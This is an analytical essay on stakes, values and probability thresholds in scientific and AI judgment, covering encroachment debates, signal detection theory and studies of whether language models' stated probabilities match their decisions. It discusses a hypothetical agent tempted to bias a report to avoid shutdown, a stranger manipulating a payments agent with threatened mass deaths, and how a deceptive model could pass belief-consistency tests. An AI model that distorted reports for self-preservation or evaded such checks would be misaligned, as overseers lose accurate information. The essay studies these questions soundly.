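Brown objects from the opposite direction. He thinks that Douglas gives evidence "lexical priority", meaning that we may consult values only after we have weighed the evidence. In his view, the evidence should not always take precedence, because a value judgment can rest on good reasons and a piece of evidence can be faulty. Douglas's defenders can accept part of this. A finding that a pesticide is harmless to farmworkers may deserve a second look because so much depends on it. But no one has a reason to change the estimate unless they find something wrong when they recheck it.

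The case for a direct role for values is stronger when a claim is itself partly about values. Resnik and Elliott list "health", "aggression" and "invasive species" among the scientific terms that carry moral or social connotations, and *Towards a direct role for values in the heart of science* explores whether values may play a direct role even in the core of science. A classifier that labels messages as abusive needs a definition of abuse, and that definition affects the probabilities it assigns. Once its developers have settled on one, though, Douglas's rule applies as before, because wanting a message to be innocent has no bearing on whether it fits the definition.

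### The new demarcation problem

In *The new demarcation problem*, Holman and Wilholt (2022) gave a name to the problem of telling legitimate influences of values on science from illegitimate ones. The name refers to the older demarcation problem of telling science from pseudoscience. Holman and Wilholt sort the existing answers to the new problem into five families, which Resnik and Elliott describe and criticize.

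| Family | An influence is legitimate if | Main worry |
|---|---|---|
| Axiological | It promotes the right values | People disagree about which values are right |
| Functionalist | It plays a permitted role in the reasoning | Values can skew research even from a permitted role |
| Consequentialist | It helps science achieve the right aims | Scientists could neglect good evidence in pursuit of the aim |
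| Coordinative | It fits what users of the research expect, through shared conventions, disclosure or consultation | One convention won't suit every user, and many conventions are hard to disclose fully |
| Systemic | The research community is set up to criticize it adequately | The side with more money can outspend its critics |

Douglas's rule is functionalist, and so is Steel and Whyte's. Resnik and Elliott doubt that any single criterion will work, partly because Popper's criterion of testability failed to separate science from non-science. For example, the astrological claim that Mars causes violence is easy to test, but this doesn't make astrology a science. Resnik and Elliott instead propose 18 norms, including honesty, rigor and transparency, and would judge a study by how well it meets them overall.

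This suits a court that has to decide whether a study is good enough to admit as evidence. It is less helpful to an engineer who wants to know whether an alarm stayed silent for a good reason, because people can weigh 18 norms in many different ways. *Contextual Values and the legitimate illegitimate distinction* offers a more useful diagnosis: philosophers often fail to separate concerns that rest on different reasons and need different remedies. With an AI system, these concerns include whether a preference changed the estimate, whose losses were counted in setting the threshold, and what users knew about the threshold. A system could do well on one of these and badly on the others.

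### Whether stakes affect what people may believe

Philosophers who study knowledge have had a parallel debate about ordinary beliefs. The best-known example is a pair of cases that Jason Stanley discussed in a 2005 book. Hannah is driving home on a Friday and plans to deposit her paycheck, but the line at the bank is long. She remembers that the bank was open on a Saturday two weeks ago. In one version, little depends on when she deposits the check, and it seems right to say she knows the bank will be open tomorrow. In the other, she has a large bill due and almost no money in her account. Her evidence is the same, but many people hesitate to say she knows.

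Stanley concluded that whether someone knows something can depend on what is at stake for them, a view philosophers call "pragmatic encroachment". Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath defended it by arguing that if you know something, it is well enough supported for you to act on it. By this principle, Hannah doesn't know that the bank will be open, because it would be foolish for her to skip the line when the bill is due.

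The threshold formula reproduces the difference between the two cases. Suppose Hannah is 95% sure the bank will be open, and waiting in line unnecessarily is a loss of 1. If finding the bank closed would be a loss of 5, she needs to be at least 5/6, or about 83%, sure that it will be open to drive home. If it would be a loss of 100, she needs to be about 99% sure.

But the formula does not show that her knowledge has changed. Critics say that Hannah knows equally well, or equally badly, in both cases, and that the cases differ only in how wise it is for her to act. They also find it odd that, under encroachment, Hannah could lose her knowledge of the bank's hours by opening a bill, while a friend with the same evidence and no bill would keep it.

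"Moral encroachment" extends the idea to moral stakes, often for the person the belief is about. A standard example is a guest at a club who assumes that a Black man there is a waiter because nearly all the other Black people in the building are. Rima Basu argues that such a belief can wrong the man even if the guest never acts on it. Renée Bolinger emphasizes the risk of relying on generalizations about race, since the resulting mistakes repeatedly affect the same people. Sarah Moss argues that the guest has a moral duty to keep in mind that this man may be an exception.

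Evidentialists, who hold that only evidence bears on what people should believe, think they can explain what is wrong in such cases without encroachment. Georgi Gardiner argues that prejudiced beliefs usually fail by ordinary standards of evidence. The guest may have ignored the man's clothes, for example, or concluded that he was a waiter when the evidence showed only that he probably was. If the evidence does make it probable that he is a waiter, an evidentialist can say that the wrong is in handing him a coat, not in the belief.

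For an AI system, which part of the judgment the stakes affect matters more than who is right about the word "knowledge". On some encroachment views, stakes change how much evidence a belief requires. On others, stakes are themselves reasons for or against a belief, or they change how confident one should be. Only the first kind of view fits easily with Douglas's rule.

### Stakes and the beliefs of AI systems

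In *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief*, Ma and Valton (2023) apply encroachment to AI. They count a system's prediction as a belief, or at least something like one, if the system is disposed to reason and act as though it were true. They suggest that an algorithm should require more or stronger evidence to predict a life-threatening prostate cancer than to predict flu. In their illustration, both predictions start at a probability of 75%. A review of symptoms is enough to predict flu, but the system also requires an MRI scan and then a biopsy to predict cancer. These tests leave the probability at 75% but reduce the uncertainty around it.

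Whether higher stakes call for more evidence depends on which error is worse. If a prediction of cancer leads straight to surgery, Ma and Valton's demand for more tests seems right. If it leads only to a follow-up scan, and missing a cancer is 19 times as bad as scanning someone needlessly, then a 5% probability of cancer is enough to justify the scan. The threshold is this low because the stakes of missing a cancer are high.

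Ma and Valton say in passing that they favor views on which stakes change the threshold, but they give no argument and decline to take a stand. Elsewhere they leave open the option of adjusting confidence directly. They suggest that an algorithm used to estimate the risk that a child is being mistreated, as some agencies use, may have a moral obligation to directly raise its confidence in what the child says, or to require less evidence before believing the child.

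A good argument for lowering the threshold for a visit, instead of raising the estimate, is that it protects the child without misleading people who use the estimate for other decisions. Suppose the evidence, including the child's account, makes mistreatment 20% likely. If a missed case is nine times as bad as a needless visit, the threshold for a visit is 10%, so a caseworker should visit without anyone adjusting the estimate. Now suppose the algorithm instead reports 50% because a missed case is worse than a needless visit. The caseworker still visits, but a judge may later use the same figure to decide whether to take the child away from the family. If the judge considers a wrongful removal and a wrongful failure to remove equally bad, the threshold for removal is 50%, and the inflated estimate is enough for removal even though the evidence supports only 20%.

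Changing a threshold doesn't make an inaccurate estimate more accurate, however. Ma and Valton discuss COMPAS, an algorithm that predicts whether defendants will commit further crimes. It gave a risk score of 8 to Brisha Borden, a Black woman whose record consisted of four juvenile misdemeanors, and a score of 3 to Vernon Prater, a white man who had committed two armed robberies and attempted a third. They think that taking the stakes into account might have made such predictions less biased and perhaps more accurate. But if a court had required a score of 9 before treating anyone as high-risk, Borden would have benefited and both scores would have been just as inaccurate. More accurate scores would have required better data or a better model.

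### A working test

The test below is a new synthesis, and none of the philosophers above proposes it in this form. An influence on an AI system's judgment is legitimate if:

1. It works through the cost of being wrong about the question at hand.
2. It leaves the probability estimate alone, given the same evidence.
3. It reverses when the costs reverse.
4. It reflects costs that the decision-maker is entitled to weigh.
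5. The people responsible for the system can state it openly.

The first two conditions come from Hempel and Douglas. The reversal condition is included because motives are hard to observe. If the factory's two error costs were swapped, its alert threshold would rise from 0.10 to 0.90, and a system that responds to error costs should become much more reluctant to send alerts. A preference for hearing that the factory is safe would favour sending no alert both before and after the swap.

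The entitlement condition excludes cases like that of a company that leaves its workers' injuries out of its costs. Such a company meets the first three conditions, but it has no right to ignore those injuries.

Openness matters partly because, as Douglas argues, people who rely on experts should be able to see how the experts weighed the consequences of error. Openness also helps expose distortion. A company can announce that it sends an alert at a 10% probability because a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and the rule will still work. But if it announced that it lowers its estimates because the directors dislike inspections, readers would raise them to compensate.

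### Hard cases

High stakes can justify a longer search even when they don't affect the threshold, because the value of more evidence depends on the size of the two costs, not just their ratio. In the factory, an alert has an expected cost of 0.85, so even a search certain to reveal the truth would be worth only that much. If both costs were ten times as large, the threshold would still be 0.10, but the same search would be worth 8.5.

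Searching longer only when the first answer is unwelcome is more suspicious, and psychologists have studied this habit in people too. Suppose each reading of the log is independent and right 80% of the time. If the first reading finds no hazard, the system stops. If it finds one, the system reads the log up to twice more and drops the alert as soon as either reading finds nothing. The board then hears of only 51% of real hazards, compared with 80% if the system had read the log once. Each reading was done properly, but the system combined them badly. Two readings that find a hazard and one that doesn't should leave the estimated probability of a hazard where it was after the first reading, but the system drops the alert.

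Checking only one kind of answer can be legitimate. A hospital may confirm positive results before operating but accept negative ones without rechecking them, because a needless operation does so much harm. If missed diagnoses became the worse error, the hospital should recheck its negative results instead, whereas a system that was only avoiding bad news would keep rechecking the positive ones.

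A user's feelings are harder to classify. Suppose someone who has put their savings into a restaurant asks a chatbot whether it is likely to survive the year. Hearing "probably not" would distress them whether the answer was true or false, so the test excludes that distress, just as it excludes the embarrassment in the factory. Needless distress from a false warning does count, because it results from the error. The chatbot can also consider the user's feelings when deciding how gently to put the answer.

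Ma and Valton would go further in some cases, suggesting that a therapy program for people with low self-esteem perhaps ought to believe that a patient can improve and live happily, even without evidence. But the program can work towards improvement in every session without raising its estimate of the patient's chances, and the patient's doctor may need that estimate to be accurate.

Only some effects on an operator's profit are legitimate reasons to change how much evidence a system requires. If a false alarm would close the factory for a day, the operator may count the lost income as a cost of error, but it may not count the money it would save by never hearing about a real hazard. An instruction to "protect profits" is ambiguous between the two, so a system that follows it could count either.

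The system's own continuation is a similar case. Suppose an AI agent works out from the log that a fault in its own software caused the incidents, and that the operator will probably shut it down if it reports this. The shutdown would follow from a true report, so it is not a consequence of error. The decision also belongs to the operator, who needs an accurate report to make it. Replacing a sound system because of a false alarm would be a consequence of error, but the operator can account for that when setting the threshold. Someone who thinks AI systems have interests could ask the operator to consider those interests when deciding on the shutdown, without wanting them to affect the report.

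### Tiny chances of enormous harm

Some cases can pass the whole test and still look wrong. Suppose a stranger writes to an agent that handles a company's payments and says that a million people will die unless it sends $1,000. If the company values a life at $10 million, the threshold for paying is about a one in ten billion chance that the claim is true. The agent can hardly be sure enough that the stranger is lying to refuse. If it somehow is, the stranger can simply write again and say that a billion people will die, which lowers the threshold to about one in ten trillion.

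Douglas advises ignoring very small chances. She says the chance of being hit by a meteorite is so small that the consequences aren't worth considering. This is sensible for someone going for a walk, but it doesn't follow from the formula. A one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people amounts to one expected death, and most people would pay $1,000 to prevent that.

A better reason for refusing is that nobody should trust estimates this small. Showing with 95% confidence that something happens less than once in a million cases takes about three million cases in which it doesn't happen. Nobody has checked an AI system's judgments about strangers who make threats on nearly that many cases. Paying also has a small chance of causing a disaster, for example by funding an attack, and the agent has no good way to tell whether that chance is larger than the chance of preventing one.

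The developer could therefore set a probability floor, such as one in 100,000, below which the agent doesn't act on a claimed harm by itself but can refer it to a person. A floor makes the agent much harder to exploit, but it is somewhat arbitrary and would lead the agent to neglect some real dangers. Engineers at nuclear plants rightly plan for accidents they consider less likely than that in any given year. Their estimates rest on detailed models and records of how components fail, while the stranger has offered only a message. A floor that applied only to poorly supported estimates would cover the stranger's claim but not the engineers' accidents. The agent would then have to judge how well the evidence supports a probability as well as what the probability is, much as Ma and Valton's cancer algorithm orders a biopsy when its estimate is already 75%.

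## What a system's choices reveal about its beliefs and its thresholds

The working test is whether the stakes left a system's probability estimate unchanged. An outside observer often sees only the system's choices, such as which logs led to an alert, and has to infer the estimate from them. This is difficult because probabilities and stakes affect a choice only in combination.

### Why one choice fits many explanations

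Dividing the expected cost of silence by the expected cost of an alert gives another way to write the factory's alert rule. The system should send an alert when

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{C_M}{C_{FA}} \ge 1.$$

The first fraction is the odds of a hazard, and the second is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. Only their product affects the choice, so halving the odds has the same effect as halving the harm of a miss.

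Suppose one system reads every log accurately but treats a miss as 4 times as bad as a false alarm. Another uses the original figure of 9 but divides the odds of every hazard by 2.25, because its operator would rather there were none. When the evidence makes a hazard 15% likely, the accurate system estimates 15% and the distorted system estimates about 7%. Multiplying each system's odds by its figure for a miss gives 0.71 in both cases, which is below 1, so both stay silent. When the evidence makes a hazard 25% likely, the result is 1.33 for both, and both send an alert. They make the same choice on every possible log, so watching their choices for longer would not show which system is distorted.

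An observer who knows the costs involved in a second decision can use it to tell the two systems apart. The maintenance manager from the earlier example wants to inspect at any probability above 8%. If both systems apply that threshold correctly, only the accurate one orders an inspection for the log where the probability is 15%. This inference depends on the observer's assumption that both systems accepted the manager's costs as stated.

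### What a full set of preferences leaves open

Would observing many more decisions remove the need for such assumptions? In general it would not. Decision theorists call the value of an outcome to an agent its utility. An agent that maximizes expected utility picks the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$\sum_s P(s)\,U(a,s),$$

where $s$ runs over the possible states of the world. One can replace $P$ with almost any other set of probabilities $Q$ and get the same totals, by multiplying each utility by $P(s)/Q(s)$. In the factory, an estimate of 0.15 with costs of 1 and 9 gives an expected cost of 0.85 for an alert and 1.35 for silence. An estimate of 0.06 gives the same two figures if a false alarm costs about 0.90 and a miss costs 22.5.

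The usual remedy is to assume that some prize, such as a dollar, is worth the same to the agent in every state, so that bets for dollars reveal probabilities. In 1990, the statisticians Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane and the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld showed that the inferred probabilities depend on which prize an observer assumes has a constant value. In a simplified version of one of their examples, someone is indifferent between getting $1 if it rains tomorrow and getting $1 if it doesn't. If a dollar is worth the same to them either way, they think rain is 50% likely. But suppose a dollar will buy 100 yen if it rains and 150 yen if it doesn't. The same person is then indifferent between 100 yen if it rains and 150 yen if it doesn't, so an observer who assumes that yen have a constant value will conclude that they think rain is 60% likely.

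Richard Jeffrey, who had told Rudner that scientists should report probabilities, later developed a theory in which agents rank propositions by how much they would welcome learning that each is true. The mathematician Ethan Bolker worked out how far such a ranking determines the agent's probabilities, and even a complete ranking usually fits many pairs of probabilities and utilities. If one sets the utility of learning nothing to 0, then $P$ and $U$ fit the ranking exactly as well as

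$$P'(X) = P(X)\,[1 + c\,U(X)], \qquad U'(X) = \frac{U(X)}{1 + c\,U(X)}$$

for any number $c$ that keeps $1 + c\,U(X)$ positive. The probabilities are unique only if utilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit.

When $c$ is positive, $P'$ is higher than $P$ for welcome propositions and lower for unwelcome ones, as one would expect from wishful thinking. Suppose an agent puts the probability of a hazard at 15%, with a utility of −8.5 for a hazard and 1.5 for a safe factory. With $c$ at 0.07, the transformation describes a second agent that puts the probability of a hazard at about 6% and its utility at about −21. The second agent thinks a hazard is less likely but dreads it more, and these differences cancel, so both agents have the same preferences.

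AI systems state probabilities as well as make choices, and people like the maintenance manager rely on those probabilities. This makes an AI system different from an idealized agent that only makes choices. Some would say that if no preference could distinguish the two agents, there is no fact about which probability is the real one, and that view is reasonable for the idealized kind of agent.

### Asking for the probability

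The obvious alternative is to ask for the probability and pay for accuracy. In *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (1988, reprinted by Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld in 1999), Kadane and Robert Winkler worked out when this succeeds. They considered an expert who reports whatever probability maximizes the expert's own expected utility under three procedures: lotteries, scoring rules (payments that depend on how close the reported probability comes to what happens), and promissory notes that pay out if the event occurs.

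If each extra dollar is worth the same to the expert, all three procedures give the expert's real probability. But most people value an extra dollar less as they get richer. The lottery procedure still works for them if they have no other stake in the event, which Kadane and Winkler call the "no-stakes condition". The other two procedures also need the payments to be very small. If they do have another stake in the event, all three procedures can give the wrong probability.

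For example, suppose the factory's owner thinks a hazard is 15% likely and would lose half their wealth if it were real. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to wealth, a dollar is worth twice as much to the owner if the hazard is real. The owner should pay up to 0.30/(0.30 + 0.85), or about 26 cents, for a small note that pays $1 if the hazard is real, because the note also acts as insurance. Someone who read the price as a probability would think the owner had overestimated the danger, even though the owner had read the log accurately. Stakes can therefore distort a reported probability even when they don't affect the belief behind it.

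### Signal detection theory

Researchers who know which factories were hazardous can learn more from a system's alerts. Signal detection theory lets them measure separately how well the system distinguishes hazardous cases from safe ones and how readily it sends an alert. In the simplest version, the system gives each log a score and sends an alert when the score is above a cutoff. The scores for safe logs follow a bell curve centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the scores for hazardous logs follow the same curve shifted up by $d'$.

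Let $H$ be the share of hazards that lead to an alert, and $F$ the share of safe logs that do. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)],$$

where $z$ converts a share into standard deviations on the bell curve, so that $z(0.5)$ is 0 and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. Researchers call $d'$ the sensitivity and $c$ the criterion. The criterion is the distance from the midpoint between the two curves to the cutoff, so a positive $c$ means that the system is reluctant to send alerts.

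| System | Hazards that lead to an alert | Safe logs that lead to an alert | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, cutoff at 1 | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
| Less informative logs, cutoff at 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 1 | 0 |
| Original logs, cutoff raised to 2 | 50% | 2% | 2 | 1 |
| Cutoff at 1, every score lowered by 1 | 50% | 2% | 2 | 1 |

The last two rows are the same in every column but have different causes. Raising the cutoff is a threshold shift, whereas lowering every score could be motivated distortion.

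An influence on perception can change the measured criterion without changing $d'$, as Witt, Taylor and colleagues argue in *Signal Detection Measures Cannot Distinguish Perceptual Biases from Response Biases* (2015). For example, if a visual illusion with arrowheads at the ends of lines makes every line look a centimeter longer, people will call more lines "long", but they will be just as good as before at telling longer lines from shorter ones. Psychologists have often assumed that an influence on perception must change $d'$, and so have concluded that a change in the criterion alone must come from the decision.

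Some distortions do affect $d'$. Suppose the system explains away incidents, so that only the scores of hazardous logs fall by 1. Hits then drop to 50% while false alarms stay at 16%, and $d'$ falls from 2 to 1. A drop like this shows that something other than the cutoff has changed, but the cause could as easily be carelessness as a preference. If $d'$ stays the same, the system may still be shifting every log's score by the same amount.

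### Why the cutoff depends on the base rate

Even if researchers could rule out distorted scores, they could not read a system's error costs from its cutoff alone. They would also need the base rate, which is how common hazards are among the cases the system sees. Kaivanto and Steel give a formula for the cutoff that minimizes expected cost. With $b$ for the base rate, it is

$$k^* = \frac{d'}{2} + \frac{1}{d'}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{1-b}{b}\times\frac{C_{FA}}{C_M}\right).$$

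In the table, the cutoff of 2 is right if 10% of factories have hazards and a miss is about 1.2 times as bad as a false alarm. It is also right if 1.5% of factories have hazards and a miss is 9 times as bad. Someone who assumed the wrong base rate could accuse a careful company of neglecting its workers.

Kaivanto and Steel apply the same reasoning to the 5% significance level that many sciences use. For a test with a $d'$ of 2, that level minimizes expected loss only when the odds against a hypothesis, multiplied by how many times as bad a false positive is as a miss, equal 3.63. If false hypotheses are twice as common as true ones, a false positive must be about 1.8 times as bad as a miss. If they are ten times as common, a miss must be nearly three times as bad as a false positive. The same significance level is therefore compatible with opposite views about which error is worse. Kaivanto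 and Steel note, as Magnus does, that the people who use a cutoff may not hold the values that would justify it.

Kaivanto and Steel give the example of tuberculosis, which can be up to 17 times as common in US prisons as in the general population. They write that using the general cutoff for such a group can be interpreted as placing a lower value on its members' lives. At 17 times the prevalence, a clinic that kept the general cutoff would be acting as if a missed case in a prisoner were about one-seventeenth as bad as one in someone else. But the clinic may just not know how common tuberculosis is in prisons, in which case its doctors need better information. Doctors who did know and still used the general cutoff would be morally at fault.

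### Comparing what a model states with what it does

A researcher can ask a language model for a probability, then describe the same case in a new conversation and ask for a decision. The second conversation contains no trace of the first. This experiment is difficult to run on people because they tend to remember the probability they just stated, which can affect what they do next. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to test whether a model's stated probabilities could be the beliefs behind its decisions. One of its motivating examples is a medical model that asks patients too few questions. Its developer would want to know whether the model is overconfident about the diagnosis or is treating each question as a burden on the patient, because the two problems need different remedies.

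They do not assume that a model maximizes expected utility exactly. Instead, they consider any agent that chooses its probabilities $q_a$ of taking each action so as to maximize

$$\sum_a q_a \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid x)\,u(a,\theta) \;-\; C(q).$$

Here $x$ is the description of the case, and $\theta$ is the truth, for example 1 if a patient has a disease and 0 if not. The term $C(q)$ is a penalty that allows for imperfect choices. Depending on its form, it can describe an agent that chooses somewhat randomly while favoring better actions, or one that stays close to a default habit. The utility $u$ can take almost any form, but it may depend only on the action and the truth. If it could also depend on other details of the case, one could explain any behavior by saying that the agent likes that action for that patient.

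An agent of this kind whose stated probability $p$ is its real belief has to meet two conditions. The first is that its action adds no information about the truth to someone who already knows $p$:

$$a \perp \theta \mid p.$$

Suppose a model states a 30% probability of illness for each of 100 patients, and 30 of them turn out to be ill. In separate conversations, it diagnoses 40 of the 100 as ill. If the stated 30% reflects all the information the model has, about 12 of those 40 should be ill. If 24 of them are, the model must have used information in its diagnoses that its stated probability didn't reflect.

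The second condition is that choices move in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. Let $d_a = u(a,1) - u(a,0)$, which is how much better an action is when the patient is ill than when the patient is healthy. Then for any two stated probabilities $p < p'$,

$$\sum_a q_a(p)\,d_a \;\le\; \sum_a q_a(p')\,d_a.$$

With two actions, this means that the model should diagnose illness at least as often when its stated probability of illness is 60% as when it is 40%. The sum extends the idea to three or more actions, such as diagnosing illness, ruling it out and deferring. Nobody knows a language model's utilities, so Yamin and colleagues search for values of $d_a$ that would fit the choices, and count a violation only if no values fit.

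They also prove, conversely, that if a model meets both conditions, some agent of roughly this kind really holds the stated probabilities and produces exactly the same data. Any other test that could show the stated probabilities aren't the model's real beliefs would therefore need either data beyond those probabilities, the model's actions and the true outcomes, or an assumption about the model's utilities.

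### How far the models failed

Yamin and colleagues ran the test on four clinical tasks. Two used real data, from electrocardiogram records for heart disease and from a US telephone survey for diabetes. The other two used statistical models that a pediatrics expert had built, one for fever and one for colic in crying infants. For each task they took 200 cases and repeated the questions five times. The language models, all from 2025, were DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning.

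All 16 combinations of model and task violated the first condition. To measure the size of the violations, Yamin and colleagues trained one statistical model to predict each patient's true condition from the stated probability alone, and another to predict it from the stated probability and the decision. The table shows how much adding the decision reduced the squared error.

| Task | GPT-5, minimal | GPT-5, high | DeepSeek R1 | Llama 4 Scout |
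|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 18% | 10% | 22% | 15% |
| Infant crying | 6% | 7% | −3% | 11% |
| Fever | 0% | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| Diabetes | 0% | 1% | 0% | 30% |

Yamin and colleagues describe the discrepancies as small for the strongest models. This is fair for three of the tasks but not for heart disease, where even the decisions of GPT-5 with high reasoning contained a good deal of information missing from its stated probabilities. Poor calibration does not explain the violations, since they remained after the researchers adjusted the stated probabilities to match how often patients were ill.

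The models did better on the second condition. In 9 of the 16 combinations, choices clearly moved in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. The results in another 6 were compatible with choices that sometimes stayed level, and only Llama 4 Scout on the fever task clearly violated the condition.

Yamin and colleagues also checked whether stated probabilities changed when they told a model it would be scored on its squared error. For GPT-5 with high reasoning, the typical change was 7 percentage points, no more than its answers varied when it got the same question repeatedly. For Llama 4 Scout, the typical change was 22 points, about twice its usual variation. A developer who relied on Llama 4 Scout's stated probabilities would need to account for the wording of the request as well as the evidence.

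An honest model can violate the first condition just because its answers are inconsistent, so a violation does not show that the model is hiding something. Across all the models and tasks, answers to a repeated question had a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. If each stated probability is a noisy measurement of a steadier belief, the decision is a second measurement of that belief, and two measurements are more informative than one.

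Yamin and colleagues compare passing the test to failing to falsify the stated beliefs, and note that it could not rule out deliberate deception by a sophisticated agent. Even a simple deception could pass. A model that halved the odds in every report but acted on the real odds would meet both conditions, because each stated figure would still correspond to exactly one belief. The factory's distorted system would also pass if it both stated 6% and acted on 6%, because the test compares a model's reports with its actions and cannot detect a preference that distorts both in the same way.

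### One belief behind many answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, deal with the noise by treating every answer as an imperfect measurement of a single hidden number $z$, the model's degree of belief. They asked nine models 16 questions about each case. Three questions asked how likely something was, as a number, on a verbal scale or as a choice between ranges. The other 13 asked for a decision. One of these came with no guidance about how bad each kind of error would be, and the other 12 expressed four thresholds in three ways each. For a threshold of 10%, for example, they told the model in one version to act if the probability was at least 10%. In another they told it that a miss was nine times as bad as a false alarm, and in the third they offered it a bet that would win nine points or lose one.

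The cases came from three areas, with 500 in each. Models had to decide whether to screen patients for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two groups in a social science experiment would have the higher average result. Smolin and Wilder assumed that the chance of saying yes to decision $j$ rises with $z$ according to

$$\ln\frac{\Pr(a_j = 1)}{1-\Pr(a_j = 1)} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \ln\frac{z}{1-z}.$$

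They inferred $z$ for each new case from some of the answers and used it to predict the others.

For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They stayed accurate when Smolin and Wilder tested the equation on areas, or ways of describing the costs, that they had left out when fitting it. For the best models, a single stated probability provided over 90% of the above-chance predictive power of all the other answers combined. Weaker models were much less predictable, and their stated probabilities were less useful for predicting the rest of their answers.

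Decisions by the highly capable models also added little information about the truth once Smolin and Wilder took the inferred belief into account. This supports the idea that noise caused part of the failure in the clinical tasks, although the models and tasks were different. Adding a second hidden number did not noticeably improve the predictions either. If a preference had affected decisions separately from belief, a second number might have captured it. But these cases gave the models no reason to prefer one answer, so the result is only weak evidence about what would happen if they had one.

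The fitted equation also gives the threshold a model actually uses, which is the value of $z$ at which it is equally likely to say yes or no. Smolin and Wilder plot these thresholds for three models. The strongest, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, came closest to the thresholds in its instructions. The weaker models' thresholds depended on how the researchers had described the costs, and these models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to take an equivalent action. Smolin and Wilder point out that this could be risk aversion, in which case the models are applying different utilities rather than making a mistake.

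These thresholds still have a version of the original problem, because Smolin and Wilder set the scale of $z$ to match the model's stated probabilities. Suppose a model is told to act at 10% but acts whenever its stated probability is above 5%. It may be using too low a threshold, or it may be stating about half the probability it acts on. Comparing the three ways of describing the stakes helps somewhat. If the gap appears only when they are described as bets, the wording is probably responsible, but if the gap is the same for all three, either explanation could be right.

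Separate conversations also have a drawback, because a model may reason its way to a different belief in each one. Smolin and Wilder tested this on 30 cases in each area with two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each case, they had the model write five pieces of reasoning without asking for a number, then asked for a probability five times after each piece. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Some of the mismatch that Yamin and colleagues found between statements and decisions may therefore have arisen because the model reasoned differently about the same patient. Smolin and Wilder also asked for probabilities and decisions separately after the same piece of reasoning, and the two generally predicted each other better than when the reasoning differed. This design keeps the reasoning fixed while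 preventing the model from choosing a decision to match a probability it has already given.

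## Human experiments on error costs and motivated reasoning

Someone who reaches a convenient conclusion may want it to be true, may think that one mistake would be worse than the other, or may have started with different beliefs. Psychologists faced the problem of telling these explanations apart long before language models existed. Early researchers assumed that wishes affect beliefs. In the 1970s, critics replied that every experiment on the subject had another explanation, because the convenient conclusions might have seemed more plausible to the participants. For example, a student who has always done well has some reason to blame one bad grade on the exam.

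### Wanting to be right and wanting a particular answer

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) reviewed this research and distinguished two kinds of goal. Someone with an accuracy goal wants to reach the right conclusion, whatever it is, while someone with a directional goal wants to reach a particular one.

Experimenters usually create accuracy goals by making a wrong judgment more serious without making any answer more attractive. They might tell participants that they will have to justify their judgments to others, or that the judgments will affect the life of the person they are evaluating. Participants then rely less on first impressions, and less on ethnic stereotypes when they grade essays. In 1985, the psychologist Philip Tetlock found evidence that this reflects more than general caution. People tend to explain someone's behavior by their character even when that person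 had little choice. General caution would have weakened judgments of character whether or not the person had chosen freely, but participants who expected to justify themselves made weaker judgments only when the person had had little choice.

Tetlock's experiments also showed that the warning reduced bias only if participants heard it before they saw the evidence. If higher stakes had affected only the threshold for reaching a verdict, a late warning should have worked too. So the higher stakes probably made people read the evidence more carefully.

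Extra care does not always help, though. In several studies, incentives or instructions to be accurate did not remove the bias, probably because participants did not know a better method. In one study, participants who expected to have to justify their predictions gave more weight to irrelevant details about a person. Errors that persist in a high-stakes task are therefore not good evidence of a hidden preference.

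Kunda proposed that people with directional goals search their memories selectively for support, and believe what they want only if they find enough to persuade a neutral observer. In one set of experiments, researchers led some participants to think that introversion was desirable and others that extraversion was. The first group recalled introverted episodes from their own lives more quickly. But in a related study, extraverts who had learned that introversion was an advantage still rated themselves as much more extraverted than introverts did. What participants already knew about themselves limited how much their wishes affected their beliefs.

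### Waiting for a better result

The best-known experiment on this kind of bias used a fake medical test. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* describes how the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez pretended to test participants for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each participant put saliva on a strip and waited to see whether it turned green. Some believed green meant they had the deficiency, and others believed it meant they didn't. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed color, so the same result was good news for one group and bad news for the other.

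Participants for whom the result was bad news took longer to accept that the test had finished, and were more likely to test themselves again. In another of Ditto and Lopez's experiments, participants judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards with mostly unflattering information, and could stop whenever they reached a conclusion. They turned over more cards if they liked the student.

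Ditto and Lopez (1992) described these results as a difference in "decision criteria", meaning that people need less information to reach a conclusion they like than one they dislike. This explains why participants could eventually accept bad news, which they would not do if they believed whatever they wanted. It also complicates the distinction between a threshold shift and motivated distortion. A participant might estimate the chance of illness accurately and still demand more evidence before accepting that they are ill. This would be a threshold shift, but it would fail the working test because it came from a preference for one answer.

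However, the retesting can be explained without any such preference. Suppose that 5% of people have the deficiency, the test is right 90% of the time, and repeat tests are independent. Suppose also that missing a deficiency is four times as bad as an unnecessary visit to the doctor, so a visit is worthwhile whenever the probability of deficiency is above 20%. A second test is useful only if it could change the decision.

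| Share of people with the deficiency | First result | Chance of deficiency | Chance if a second test disagrees | Could a second test change the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Deficient | 32% | 5% | Yes |
| 5% | Healthy | 0.6% | 5% | No |
| 50% | Deficient | 90% | 50% | No |
| 50% | Healthy | 10% | 50% | Yes |

If the deficiency is rare, a sensible person with no preference for good news would repeat the test only after a bad result, as Ditto and Lopez's participants tended to do. If it is common, that person would repeat the test only after a good result, while someone who just wants to be healthy would still repeat it after a bad one. An experimenter could therefore learn more by varying how common participants believe the deficiency to be than by measuring how long they look at the test strip.

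### Unequal costs as an explanation

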